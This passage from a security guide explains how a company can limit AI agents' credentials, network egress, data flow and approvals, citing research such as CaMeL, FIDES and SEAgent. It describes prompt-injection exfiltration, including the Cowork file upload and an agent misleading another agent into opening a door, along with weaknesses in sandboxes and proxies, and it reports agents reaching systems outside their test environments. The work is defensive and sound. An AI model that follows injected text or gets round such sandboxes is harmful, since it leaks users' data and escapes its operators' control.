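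A broker has the same limit. It prevents theft of the credential but not misuse through permitted requests. If text in a ticket leads the summary poster to request the wrong tickets, the broker will still attach the key if its policy allows the request. Kenney and colleagues scored several risks on a scale up to 25, with and without their broker. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the pattern makes sense because hiding a key doesn't reduce its permissions.

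A stricter policy can reduce the damage. If the broker allows 60 ticket reads a minute, a misled agent could read 900 tickets in 15 minutes. The summary poster might need only 40 tickets a week, so Norbury could limit it to 50 tickets per run, all from named projects.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

All these measures protect credentials that a company holds itself, but in August 2025 an attacker used tokens held by a vendor, Salesloft. Companies put Salesloft's AI chat product, Drift, on their websites and connect it to systems such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records.

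The intrusion began months earlier. According to The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, later got into Drift's AWS environment and took tokens for customers' integrations. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of what followed:

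- From 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts.
- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.
- On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration. The attacker had used them on 9 August to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

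*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google's threat intelligence group told the news site it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations, though some of them may not have lost data. Google's own account doesn't give the number of organizations affected.

The tokens were valid, so the attacker didn't have to mislead the chatbot or exploit a flaw in Salesforce. A customer's own vault couldn't have protected tokens that Drift stored, and the customer's firewall couldn't have blocked requests sent to Salesforce from outside the customer's network.

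The attacker also searched the exported records for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed that the data contained victims' secrets, according to AJC's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025). A company could therefore face attacks on systems it had never connected to Drift.

Salesloft first said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce weren't affected, but in an update Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised. Drift integrated with 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop. If one of Norbury's vendors reports a similar theft, Norbury should revoke all the tokens that vendor holds without waiting to learn which ones the attacker took.

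### Choosing and limiting hosted connectors

A hosted connector runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor usually stores the tokens the connector needs. The NSA advises companies to prefer a local MCP server when they process private data. A local server avoids giving tokens to another vendor, but Norbury would have to update and protect it, and might do so less well than a specialist.

Norbury can reasonably use Atlassian's own hosted server, since Atlassian already stores Norbury's tickets. The company that runs the assistant may still hold a token for that server, so Norbury should include it in the registry. A connector from a third company adds another place where an attacker could steal access to the same tickets, so it needs a stronger justification.

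For each hosted connector it keeps, Norbury should:

- Give the connector its own account with a narrow role. For example, a website chat that only records new enquiries doesn't need permission to export support cases.
- Set an expiry date for refresh tokens as well as access tokens, if the target system allows it.
- Make sure that its own administrator can revoke the token in the target system without the vendor's help, and practise doing so.
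- Remove passwords and keys from the data that the connector can read, and replace any it finds.
- Ask the vendor who can reach its token store, and whether access to its code or build pipeline would be enough.

Norbury can't easily check the answer to the last question, so the connector's role should be narrow enough that Norbury could tolerate losing everything the connector can read.

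## Restricting network access

Network rules can limit where an agent sends data and where a stolen token works, but only if the traffic passes through a point that enforces them. Norbury therefore has to find out where the agent, the connector and the target system each run.

### Who can filter the traffic

| Agent | Connector | Target system | What Norbury's own network can filter |
|---|---|---|---|
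| Vendor's cloud | Vendor's cloud | Online service, such as Jira | Nothing |
| Desktop app on a laptop | Vendor's cloud | Online service | Only the app's connection to the vendor |
| Vendor's cloud | Norbury's network | Norbury's own database | Traffic into and out of the connector |
| Norbury's container | Norbury's network | Online service | Everything the agent and connector send |

The second row is easy to get wrong because Claude contacts a remote MCP server from Anthropic's cloud even when the user has a desktop app open, according to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*. If Norbury blocks the server's address on Leila's laptop, Claude can still reach it. Local MCP servers use the laptop's network, so a single app can have some connectors that connect from inside the firewall and others that connect from outside it.

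When a vendor hosts both the agent and the connector, Norbury can still use the vendor's settings to control which connectors exist. On Claude's Team plan, for example, only owners can add a custom connector. But the vendor enforces these settings, and Norbury can't verify with its own equipment that they are enforced.

Many online services also let an administrator accept requests only from listed IP addresses. If Norbury lists the connector vendor's addresses, a thief who copies the connector's token can't use it from any other address. This might have limited the damage from the theft of Drift's tokens, unless the attacker sent requests from Drift's own systems. However, the vendor probably sends other customers' requests from the same addresses, so someone who can attach the stolen token to their own account with that vendor would pass the check.

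A third option is a private connection, which suits MCP servers inside Norbury's network. Without one, Norbury would have to open its firewall to the vendor's addresses. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tunnels that avoid this:

1. Norbury runs a small program inside its network, and the program opens a connection out to the vendor.
2. When someone uses the connector, the vendor passes the MCP request to that program over the open connection.
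3. The program forwards the request to the MCP server and sends back the answer.

Norbury then needs no public address for the server. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a default limit of 600 requests a minute. Anthropic offers its tunnel on request as a research preview, with no promise of uptime. The network company Cloudflare carries the traffic for Anthropic. Cloudflare can't read the requests, but it can see when Norbury's machine connects and how much data the machine sends.

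Anthropic's tunnel doesn't authenticate to the MCP server, so the server still has to check each user. Norbury's firewall can't distinguish requests to different internal servers, because they all share one encrypted outgoing connection. By default, Anthropic's program forwards requests only to private addresses, but those could include most of Norbury's internal network. Norbury should run the program on a machine that can reach only the intended MCP servers. The tunnel's keys belong in the vault, because an attacker with both the tunnel token and a private key could impersonate the program and read the requests, including users' tokens.

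### Closing the network around an agent

Norbury has much more control over agents it runs itself. Suppose it runs the reply drafter on Kubernetes, which is software for managing containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and a NetworkPolicy is a rule about which connections a pod may make or accept. Norbury can restrict the drafter in five steps:

1. **Refuse all outgoing connections.** By default, a pod can connect to anything. A policy that selects every pod and lists no destinations reverses this, but Kubernetes' *Network Policies* warns that it has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports such policies.
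2. **Allow named destinations through a proxy.** The agent can connect only to the proxy, which compares each requested name with an allowlist and makes the outside connection itself.
3. **Control name lookups.** A lookup translates a domain name into an address. The first step blocks lookups too, and it's tempting to allow them again for every pod. But a lookup can carry data out, because the name itself reaches the server responsible for that domain. The proxy should do the lookups, so that the agent needs none.
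4. **Block the cloud's internal credential address.** On many cloud machines, a program can get the machine's own credentials from 169.254.169.254. The proxy has to refuse this address too, or the agent could reach it through the proxy.
5. **Separate the agents.** Each agent needs its own allowlist and shouldn't accept connections from the others.

Kubernetes policies add up in the same way as active roles. If *n* policies apply to the drafter's outgoing traffic and Eᵢ is the set of connections that policy *i* allows, then:

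allowed(drafter) = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

If a colleague later adds a policy that lets every pod reach the web, the drafter can reach it too. Norbury can't write a policy that overrides this one, because Kubernetes network policies can only allow traffic, not deny it. So Norbury has to restrict who can create policies in that part of the cluster.

The fifth step matters for a similar reason. If agents can pass data to each other freely, each one can in effect send data to any destination on any agent's list. A shared proxy with one list for all agents has the same result.

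Kubernetes always allows traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on, so the pod may still be able to reach other services on that machine. In most implementations, network policies don't apply to a pod that shares its machine's network. Norbury should give the drafter's pod its own network and keep powerful cloud roles off the machine.

### A policy for the reply drafter

Every outside request that the drafter makes needs a credential, either for the ticketing system or for the model provider. Its credential broker can therefore also act as its proxy, and the drafter needs no other destination:

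```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: reply-drafter
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: reply-drafter
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: support-screen
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: drafter-broker
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
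      port: 8080
```

The policy lets only the application that shows drafts to staff contact the drafter. The drafter can open connections only to its broker, on port 8080. If no other policy adds to this one, Kubernetes refuses everything else, including name lookups, so the drafter has to know the broker's fixed address. The broker then applies its own list:

| Destination | Allowed requests | Credential the broker attaches |
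|---|---|---|
| Atlassian's MCP server | Searching and reading tickets | A delegated token for the employee who asks |
| The model provider's API | Asking the model for text; no file uploads | Norbury's own key |
| Any other name or address | None | None |

The drafter can no longer make web requests, which gave it its only path in the earlier count.

The broker needs its own policy, which is harder to write because it has to allow connections to Atlassian, and a standard NetworkPolicy can't specify destinations by domain name.

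### What each layer can see

A NetworkPolicy selects traffic by pod, group of pods, address range and port. An online service may use many addresses, change them without notice and share some of them with other companies. If Norbury lists the service's addresses in the policy, the broker may stop working when they change, or may be able to reach other companies' sites at the shared addresses.

Norbury might let the broker connect to any public address on the standard HTTPS port and rely on the broker's code to check the hostname. This would be a poor rule for the drafter, because a model influences its requests, but it's more reasonable for the broker, which runs fixed code.

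| Layer | What it can match | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| NetworkPolicy | Pods, addresses and ports | Domain names |
| Proxy that doesn't decrypt | The domain name the program asks for | The path, the method and the account |
| Proxy that decrypts | The whole web request | Traffic that takes another route |
| Broker or gateway | The tool, its arguments and the account | Traffic that takes another route |

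A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't verify the hostname a program gives it. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox doesn't decrypt traffic by default, and Anthropic warns that code may be able to exploit this to reach hosts that aren't allowed. Anthropic advises companies that need a stronger guarantee to use a proxy that decrypts traffic.

Decryption also lets a proxy distinguish reading from writing. In its limited network mode, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, allows only requests that read data. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, explains that this mode turns off SOCKS5 connections because the proxy can't inspect their encrypted tunnels to check whether an operation only reads.

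Name checks can also fail because a domain can point to a harmless address when the proxy checks it and to an internal one when the connection opens. Codex's optional network proxy checks what each name resolves to and blocks private addresses, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* acknowledges that this only reduces the risk. To prevent the switch completely, the proxy has to connect to the exact address it checked. OpenAI also recommends egress controls at a lower layer, such as a firewall, for companies that expect hostile name servers.

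Some programs ignore proxy settings, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to hosts on the allowlist. These include most database drivers and ordinary SSH (a common way to log in to other machines). To use them, a developer has to exempt the command from the sandbox, which also removes the command's network limits.

### Permitted domains that many customers share

Allowlists work best when a domain belongs to one organization. At code hosts, file stores and model providers, thousands of customers share a domain, so an agent allowed to send data there may be able to send Norbury's data to somebody else's account.

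In January, the network allowlist for Cowork, Anthropic's assistant that works with files on a user's computer, included the domain of Anthropic's own API. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) discusses PromptArmor's finding that the agent could store a user's files there under another customer's account. The domain rule allowed the upload because it didn't check which account the request was for.

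The Decoder reports that PromptArmor started with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, but that the manipulation also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

Preset allowlists can contain many shared domains. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists 71 preset domains for software development, including github.com, gitlab.com, google.com and azure.com. Developers need many of these to download software, and OpenAI leaves internet access off by default. But outsiders can open accounts on several of these domains, so a company that uses the preset allows connections to sites where an outsider could receive its data.

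#### Account-bound rules

Some services let a customer restrict which accounts can be used from its network. The customer's proxy adds its organization ID to each request, and the service refuses requests for any other organization. Anthropic supports this for both its website and its API, so the control covers the kind of request that Cowork's allowlist let through. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists similar controls for ChatGPT and GitHub. The ChatGPT entry covers only ChatGPT's own domains, so Norbury should check separately whether calls to OpenAI's API can be restricted.

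The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the ID, and it must overwrite any existing ID so that the agent can't supply its own. Requests that bypass the proxy aren't restricted, as Anthropic points out for the version it offers to government customers. The service also has to support the feature, and many smaller ones probably don't.

Filtering by URL path is sometimes a simpler substitute. If a code host puts each company's repositories under a separate path, a proxy can allow only Norbury's. Path rules wouldn't have helped with Cowork, because customers all upload files to the same path on Anthropic's API and only the key identifies the account.

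#### Read-only methods

Codex's cloud version can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads to any account.

The rule also blocks a lot of useful work. MCP calls over HTTP use POST even when the tool only reads a ticket, and requests to most model providers also use POST. A GET request can also carry private text in its URL, so the method limit makes data theft harder without preventing it. The limit suits an agent that looks up public documentation and has no access to private data.

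#### A broker or gateway

The drafter's broker avoids the problem by choosing the account itself. The drafter can't supply another key, and the broker doesn't offer file uploads. OpenAI's tunnel includes Harpoon, a similar component for private web services. It limits an agent to targets the customer has named in advance and methods the customer allows.

This gives the most precise control, but someone has to build and maintain every operation. That's practical for a drafter that reads tickets but much harder for a coding agent, which may run dozens of programs that each need to contact different sites. For downloads, Norbury could give coding agents an internal copy of the software packages they need and block the public sites. Someone would have to keep the copy up to date, and an agent that needed a new package would have to wait.

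### Copilot's firewall and Claude Code's sandbox

Coding agents increasingly come with network controls of their own. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on a GitHub build machine behind a firewall, while Claude Code's sandbox restricts commands on a developer's own computer. The table draws on documentation from GitHub and Anthropic:

| | Copilot cloud agent's firewall | Claude Code's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
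| Default | On | Off |
| Initial allowlist | GitHub's own hosts, package and container registries, and some others | Empty |
| Rules can match | A domain with its subdomains, or a path on one host | A domain or address, and a port |
| What it covers | Programs that the agent starts through its shell tool | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| What it leaves out | MCP servers and set-up steps | MCP servers, built-in file and web tools, and hooks (commands that run automatically) |
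| Response to an unlisted site | Blocks it and adds a warning to the pull request | Usually asks the user, or a classifier in auto mode |
| Limits the vendor acknowledges | Sophisticated attacks may get past it | Broad domains can leak data, and the proxy trusts the requested name |

Copilot has the better default, because a company that changes nothing still gets some protection. But its default list of allowed sites is broad and includes public registries where outsiders can publish packages. Claude Code's list starts empty, but its sandbox is off by default. Once the sandbox is on, users may get into the habit of approving new sites.

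Neither product's network restrictions cover MCP servers, which is a serious gap for AI tool integrations. If Norbury adds a server that can open web addresses, the agent can use it to contact sites that the firewall would block. For Claude Code, Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine, whose network rules then also cover MCP servers. GitHub Agentic Workflows similarly runs the agent in a container behind a firewall and puts its MCP servers behind a gateway.

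An administrator also has to stop people from loosening the rules. Since April, organizations have been able to manage Copilot's firewall for all their repositories at once, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). By default, people can still turn the firewall off or add destinations in individual repositories. Norbury should turn the firewall on for the whole organization and disable custom rules in repositories.

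Claude Code needs more settings. If a required component is missing, it runs commands without the sandbox, and when a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. An administrator can change both behaviours and lock the list of domains:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `sandbox.enabled` | true | Turns the sandbox on |
| `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` | true | Stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't |
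| `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands` | false | Prevents Claude from retrying commands outside the sandbox |
| `allowManagedDomainsOnly` | true | Ignores domains that developers or repositories add |

Even with these settings, developers can exempt particular commands in their own configuration. Claude Code can't run its sandbox directly on Windows, so with the second setting it won't start there. Norbury's Windows developers would have to use WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, or a container.

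Codex runs commands without network access by default. A developer can turn access on, but enforcing a domain list requires a separate setting, which is also off by default. A developer who turns on only network access gives the agent unrestricted access to the internet.

There is no good basis for ranking GitHub's and Anthropic's controls by effectiveness, because neither company's documentation gives a figure for how much data theft its control prevents. In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had reached external systems from test environments meant to contain them, so Norbury has to test its isolation as well as configure it. It has to run the test through the agent, because a command that a developer types at Claude Code's built-in shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox and can reach a blocked site even when the sandbox is working correctly.

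## Controlling data flow and requiring approval

Role-based access control checks each request separately, so an agent that may both read private files and post public comments can leak a file by doing one after the other. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this kind of access control a "gate" because it only allows or denies an agent's use of a resource. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the rules permit email at all, a misled agent can send sensitive data in a plausible message.

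A narrower role often solves this problem. It would have prevented GitLost, because that workflow didn't need to read private repositories. But some tasks need both permissions. Suppose a customer reports in public issue 812 that invoice exports fail, and Norbury has already fixed the fault in a private repository. An engineer asks an agent to tell the customer which release will contain the fix. The agent has to read the private repository to identify the release, and comment in public to reply. Any role that allows both also allows the agent to paste private source code into the comment.

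### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control labels data, carries the labels through each step, and blocks a write if the labels conflict with the destination. The idea is much older than AI agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites Denning's lattice model of 1976. *SPA* (2026) draws on two other classic models. Bell–LaPadula keeps sensitive data from reaching unauthorized destinations, and Biba keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

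Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply both ideas to agents. Each piece of data has a list of permitted readers and a mark for whether it comes from a trusted source. When a model produces something from *n* inputs, the labels merge:

readers(output) = readers(1) ∩ … ∩ readers(n)

trusted(output) = trusted(1) and … and trusted(n)

Before a tool sends data out, the system can apply two tests. The data passes the reader test if everyone at the destination may read it, which is the audience rule from the chat settings. It passes the trust test if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make the call. For issue 812, the labels develop like this:

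| Step | Label of the new material | Label of everything the model has read |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The engineer makes the request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
| 2. The agent reads the public issue | Untrusted; anyone | Untrusted; anyone |
| 3. The agent reads the private repository | Trusted; 12 engineers | Untrusted; 12 engineers |
| 4. The agent tries to comment on the issue | None; the audience is anyone | Refused |

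The comment fails the reader test because people other than the 12 engineers can read it, and it fails the trust test because a stranger's text came in at step 2. A message to a private channel for those 12 engineers would pass the reader test.

Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if the call passes either test. If the engineer asked for a public comment and the agent read only the private repository, the call would pass the trust test and private text could become public. It would pass because no outsider influenced the call, so the engineer presumably intended it. But the agent could have misunderstood the request, so Norbury might require public comments to pass both tests.

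### CaMeL and FIDES

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is one of the best-known agent designs of this kind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program of tool calls.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which data each value came from.
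3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an email address, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it. The address keeps the text's label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, it may send email to a trusted address automatically and ask the user about any other.

The labels correct a flaw in Willison's earlier "dual LLM" design, which also separated the two models. In that design, text from an outsider could lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address, and the privileged model would then send a document there.

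CaMeL still depends on its policies. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a smart-home request to grant door access to a person whose ID was in a message. CaMeL made the planned calls in the planned order, but the message supplied an attacker's ID. A policy that accepted IDs only from trusted sources would have stopped this, but it would also have refused the owner's legitimate request.

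FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it works instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. It hides untrusted tool results in named variables, which the planning model can pass to other tools without reading. The model can also read a variable's contents, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. The attack figures count successes under attack, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The other columns show the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack:

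| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Flow checks only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with flow checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many tasks that fail under simple flow checks succeed when data is hidden, but FIDES still completes only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o, so some of these failures should become less common as models improve.

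AgentDojo has no trust labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate the cost of flow control, because the protected agent must finish each task without human approval, while the unprotected one is scored as if a person approved everything it does. Many real agents ask a person before each consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that did this completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing any approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, since it had to ask only when a call failed a check. Their own version, Prudentia, gives the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around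 them, and completed 59.1%.

### Rules about paths

Ji and colleagues' SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases instead of individual pieces of data. It uses mandatory access control, a central policy that users and agents cannot override. SEAgent draws a graph of each run, with an arrow wherever information passes from one component to another, and checks it for forbidden paths before a tool call. One rule blocks any path from an unverified outside source to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Norbury could add a rule against any path from a private repository to a public comment.

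On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On API-Bank, a different benchmark used to measure usefulness, SEAgent performed about as well as the unprotected agent and blocked only two harmless tasks. Another test used several cooperating agents but enforced no policies. These results don't show how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks SEAgent would complete. Its main rule resembles the trust test in FIDES, so it would probably fail many of the tasks that FIDES fails.

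Both wrongly blocked tasks used Wikipedia and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let a stranger's text influence those actions.

SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule. Norbury should reverse this for tools that send data out.

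### Why labels are hard to use

#### Labels spread

A model reads its inputs as one stream, and the system can't determine which of them shaped a given sentence, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Under that assumption, if one ticket in 20 is restricted and a summary draws on 20 random tickets, there is a 64% chance that the whole summary becomes restricted, even if it never mentions a restricted ticket.

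*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call so that the system can drop the labels of the others. It removed more unnecessary labels than earlier methods and let none of 34 attack calls through. But zero out of 34 is compatible with a true rate of about 8% of attacks getting through, and the method kept the labels of almost all, but not all, attack inputs. Each wrongly dropped label weakens the guarantee that is the main reason to use flow control.

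Labels also miss some leaks. Suppose an agent marks a public issue "fix planned" only if a private roadmap lists the fix. Anyone who knows this rule can infer from the mark that the fix is on the roadmap, even though the agent copied no private text. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent such leaks, because they would have to block nearly every public write after a private read.

#### Somebody has to write them

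Norbury can take some reader labels from existing systems. The permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients, and a code host records who can open a repository. Trust is harder to label. Staff sometimes paste customers' words into Norbury's internal tickets, which an administrator might mark as trusted because only staff can write in them.

Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies. *APPA* (2026) reduces the initial work by accepting tools with incomplete labels. Its rules are conservative, so any call that passes with some labels missing would also pass with the full set. The company can add labels gradually, but the system may refuse some calls unnecessarily until the labels are complete.

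#### Screens have no clear tool calls

When an agent operates a screen, the same click can post a comment or delete a repository, depending on what is under the pointer, so a policy about clicks makes little sense. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce, with help from the website's developers.

Kolluri and colleagues tried another approach with an agent called Prudentia on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. They marked buttons as trusted and hid text written by users from the agent. Attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. However, Prudentia only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading the hidden text.

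*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has a model write a complete plan, including branches, before any model sees the screen. A quarantined model then reads the screenshots, and the run stops if a verifier detects an attack. This prevents on-screen text from changing the plan, but the agent can probably handle only situations the plan covers.

### Splitting one agent into several

A company can avoid most of this work by splitting incompatible permissions among separate agents, as Norbury did with its four. If an agent can't read private data, nobody needs to label its sources. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs make the same trade-off more generally by deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

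How much performance the company loses depends on how finely it divides the work. IsolateGPT, a research system, gives each tool its own isolated model and has a central model coordinate them. In Ji and colleagues' tests on tasks that needed two tools, it made 37.32% of the tool calls correctly, compared with 79.27% for an unprotected agent. It also wrongly flagged 18.31% of these harmless tasks as attacks. Norbury divides its agents by job, which keeps the tools for each job together, so it should lose less performance.

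The agents also have to stay separate. Ji and colleagues showed that a search agent with no permission to open a door could get a smart-lock agent to open it, because the smart-lock agent accepted requests from any agent. This is the confused deputy problem again, and a free-text channel between Norbury's agents would recreate it.

For issue 812, Norbury can use a much narrower channel. One agent reads the private repository and chooses one answer from a fixed list of seven releases and "not planned". Ordinary code checks the answer and inserts it into a standard public comment. A choice among eight values carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, far too little for source code. The host supplies the issue number and allows one question per issue, because the answers to many questions could add up to a larger leak. Norbury also has to approve making release numbers public, since the answer comes from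 a private source.

Similarly, labels in FIDES can record how much information a value could carry, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text but refuse a whole sentence.

These examples show where splitting works:

| Task | With separate agents |
|---|---|
| Label a public issue | Works, because it needs no private data |
| Summarise private work for staff | Works, because it needs no public channel |
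| Tell a customer which release has a fix | Works if only a value from a fixed list passes between the agents |
| Explain in public why a fix was late | Needs a person, because the explanation is free text from private sources |
| Make whatever account changes a customer's ticket asks for | Needs a person, if no agent may both read outsiders' text and change accounts |

Flow control doesn't make the last two tasks fully automatic either. It would block the public explanation and the account changes until a person approved them. But it lets one agent do all the preparation and ask for approval only when a step conflicts with the labels. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses this to let an agent that has read untrusted text keep using tools, as long as each call respects the labels. If Norbury had many tasks that mix private and public material, this flexibility might justify the work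 of labelling. For its current four agents, splitting is simpler and easier to test.

### When a person should approve

Human approval works only if the person reads what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of those testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

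Anthropic published these results to support a feature that replaces prompts with an automatic classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers might be more careful with their own code. But this doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because the environment stayed the same. The decline suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective.

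The research on flow control has this problem too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any attack that reaches an approval prompt. Flow control makes that assumption more realistic by reducing the number of prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will stop every attack.

The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It still allowed about one in nine, so it can't replace limits on the agent's account. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

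#### Which actions deserve a prompt

Norbury should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that release private information, such as deleting production data, sending money, granting access or publishing text from a private source. If an agent never needs to perform an action, removing the permission is safer than requiring approval. Reversible actions with a small audience, such as adding a harmless label, can proceed without approval.

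Asking users to approve larger decisions also helps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably concern how to do the work rather than safety, but the difference at least suggests that people read plans more closely.

Prudentia applies this to untrusted data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can read it once and declare it trustworthy instead of approving ten actions, but a careless decision then permits all ten. Kolluri and colleagues don't offer the same shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on who will receive it and why. Norbury should likewise require a separate approval for each public comment that uses private sources.

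#### What the approver has to see

A prompt that asks only whether to allow "add comment" gives the engineer almost nothing to judge. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the labels and the origin of the data. SEAgent's prompts show the path that triggered the rule and explain the risk, with refusal as the default. If the agent wrote its own reply to issue 812, a useful prompt would contain:

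| Item | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Exact text | "Release 4.2 will fix the export error." |
| Destination | Public issue 812, which anyone can read |
| Sources | The issue, written by an outsider; a private repository, open to 12 engineers |
| Reason for asking | The comment uses a private source |
| Default | Refuse |

Ordinary code should fill in this prompt from the pending tool call and the recorded labels. If the model wrote the description, text from the issue could influence what the engineer sees. The approver also needs permission to read the private source and authority to make its contents public, which the person who asked for the comment may not have.

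SEAgent also offers a button that always allows the same path in future. Norbury should omit this button for public comments, because the next comment could follow the same path with very different contents. An approval should cover only the exact text and destination on the screen. If either changes before the comment is posted, the engineer should have to approve it again.

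## Testing, logging, reviewing and revoking access

An agent can work for months on an account with far too many permissions without anyone noticing, because its normal tasks never use the extra ones. Norbury therefore has to try the forbidden operations itself. It also needs logs it can use to explain problems it didn't foresee, and a fast way to withdraw access.

### Testing refusals

A refusal test uses the agent's real credential to attempt a forbidden operation, and it passes only if the target system rejects the request. A script sends the request because the model might not send it, and then Norbury wouldn't learn whether the account could have carried out the operation.

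A gateway's refusal of a request doesn't show what the account behind it is permitted to do. Metere reports that his gateway passed all 48 of its tests and denied 31 disguised tool names without any network traffic. The tests used stand-ins for real servers, so they would have passed even if the account behind the gateway could delete a whole mailbox.

Norbury chooses 12 operations that none of its four agents should be able to perform, which gives 4 × 12 = 48 tests:

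| Forbidden operations | Issue labeller | Reply drafter | Summary poster | Log reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: read a restricted repository, comment on a public issue, push code, edit a workflow file | 4 with its credential | 4 without | 4 with its credential | 4 without |
| Jira: read a restricted security ticket, reply to a customer, delete a ticket | 3 without | 3 with its credential | 3 with its credential | 3 without |
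| Slack: read the private 9-person channel, post in a channel shared with customers | 2 without | 2 without | 2 with its credential | 2 without |
| AWS: read a stored password, delete a log file, delete a backup | 3 without | 3 without | 3 without | 3 with its credential |

In 19 tests, the agent has a credential for the system and the script uses it. The drafter acts for an employee, so Norbury creates a test employee with Leila's role. In the other 29 tests, the agent should have no credential, so the script runs in a copy of the agent's environment and tries any credential that the system's own software finds there. These tests should pass easily, but they would catch a cloud key that somebody had left on the machine.

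Each of the 19 tests has four steps:

1. Use the agent's credential for something it is allowed to do. Otherwise, an expired token would pass every test.
2. Use an administrator's account to confirm that the forbidden operation works on a dummy object with the same access rules as the real ones. Some systems answer "not found" both for hidden objects and for missing ones.
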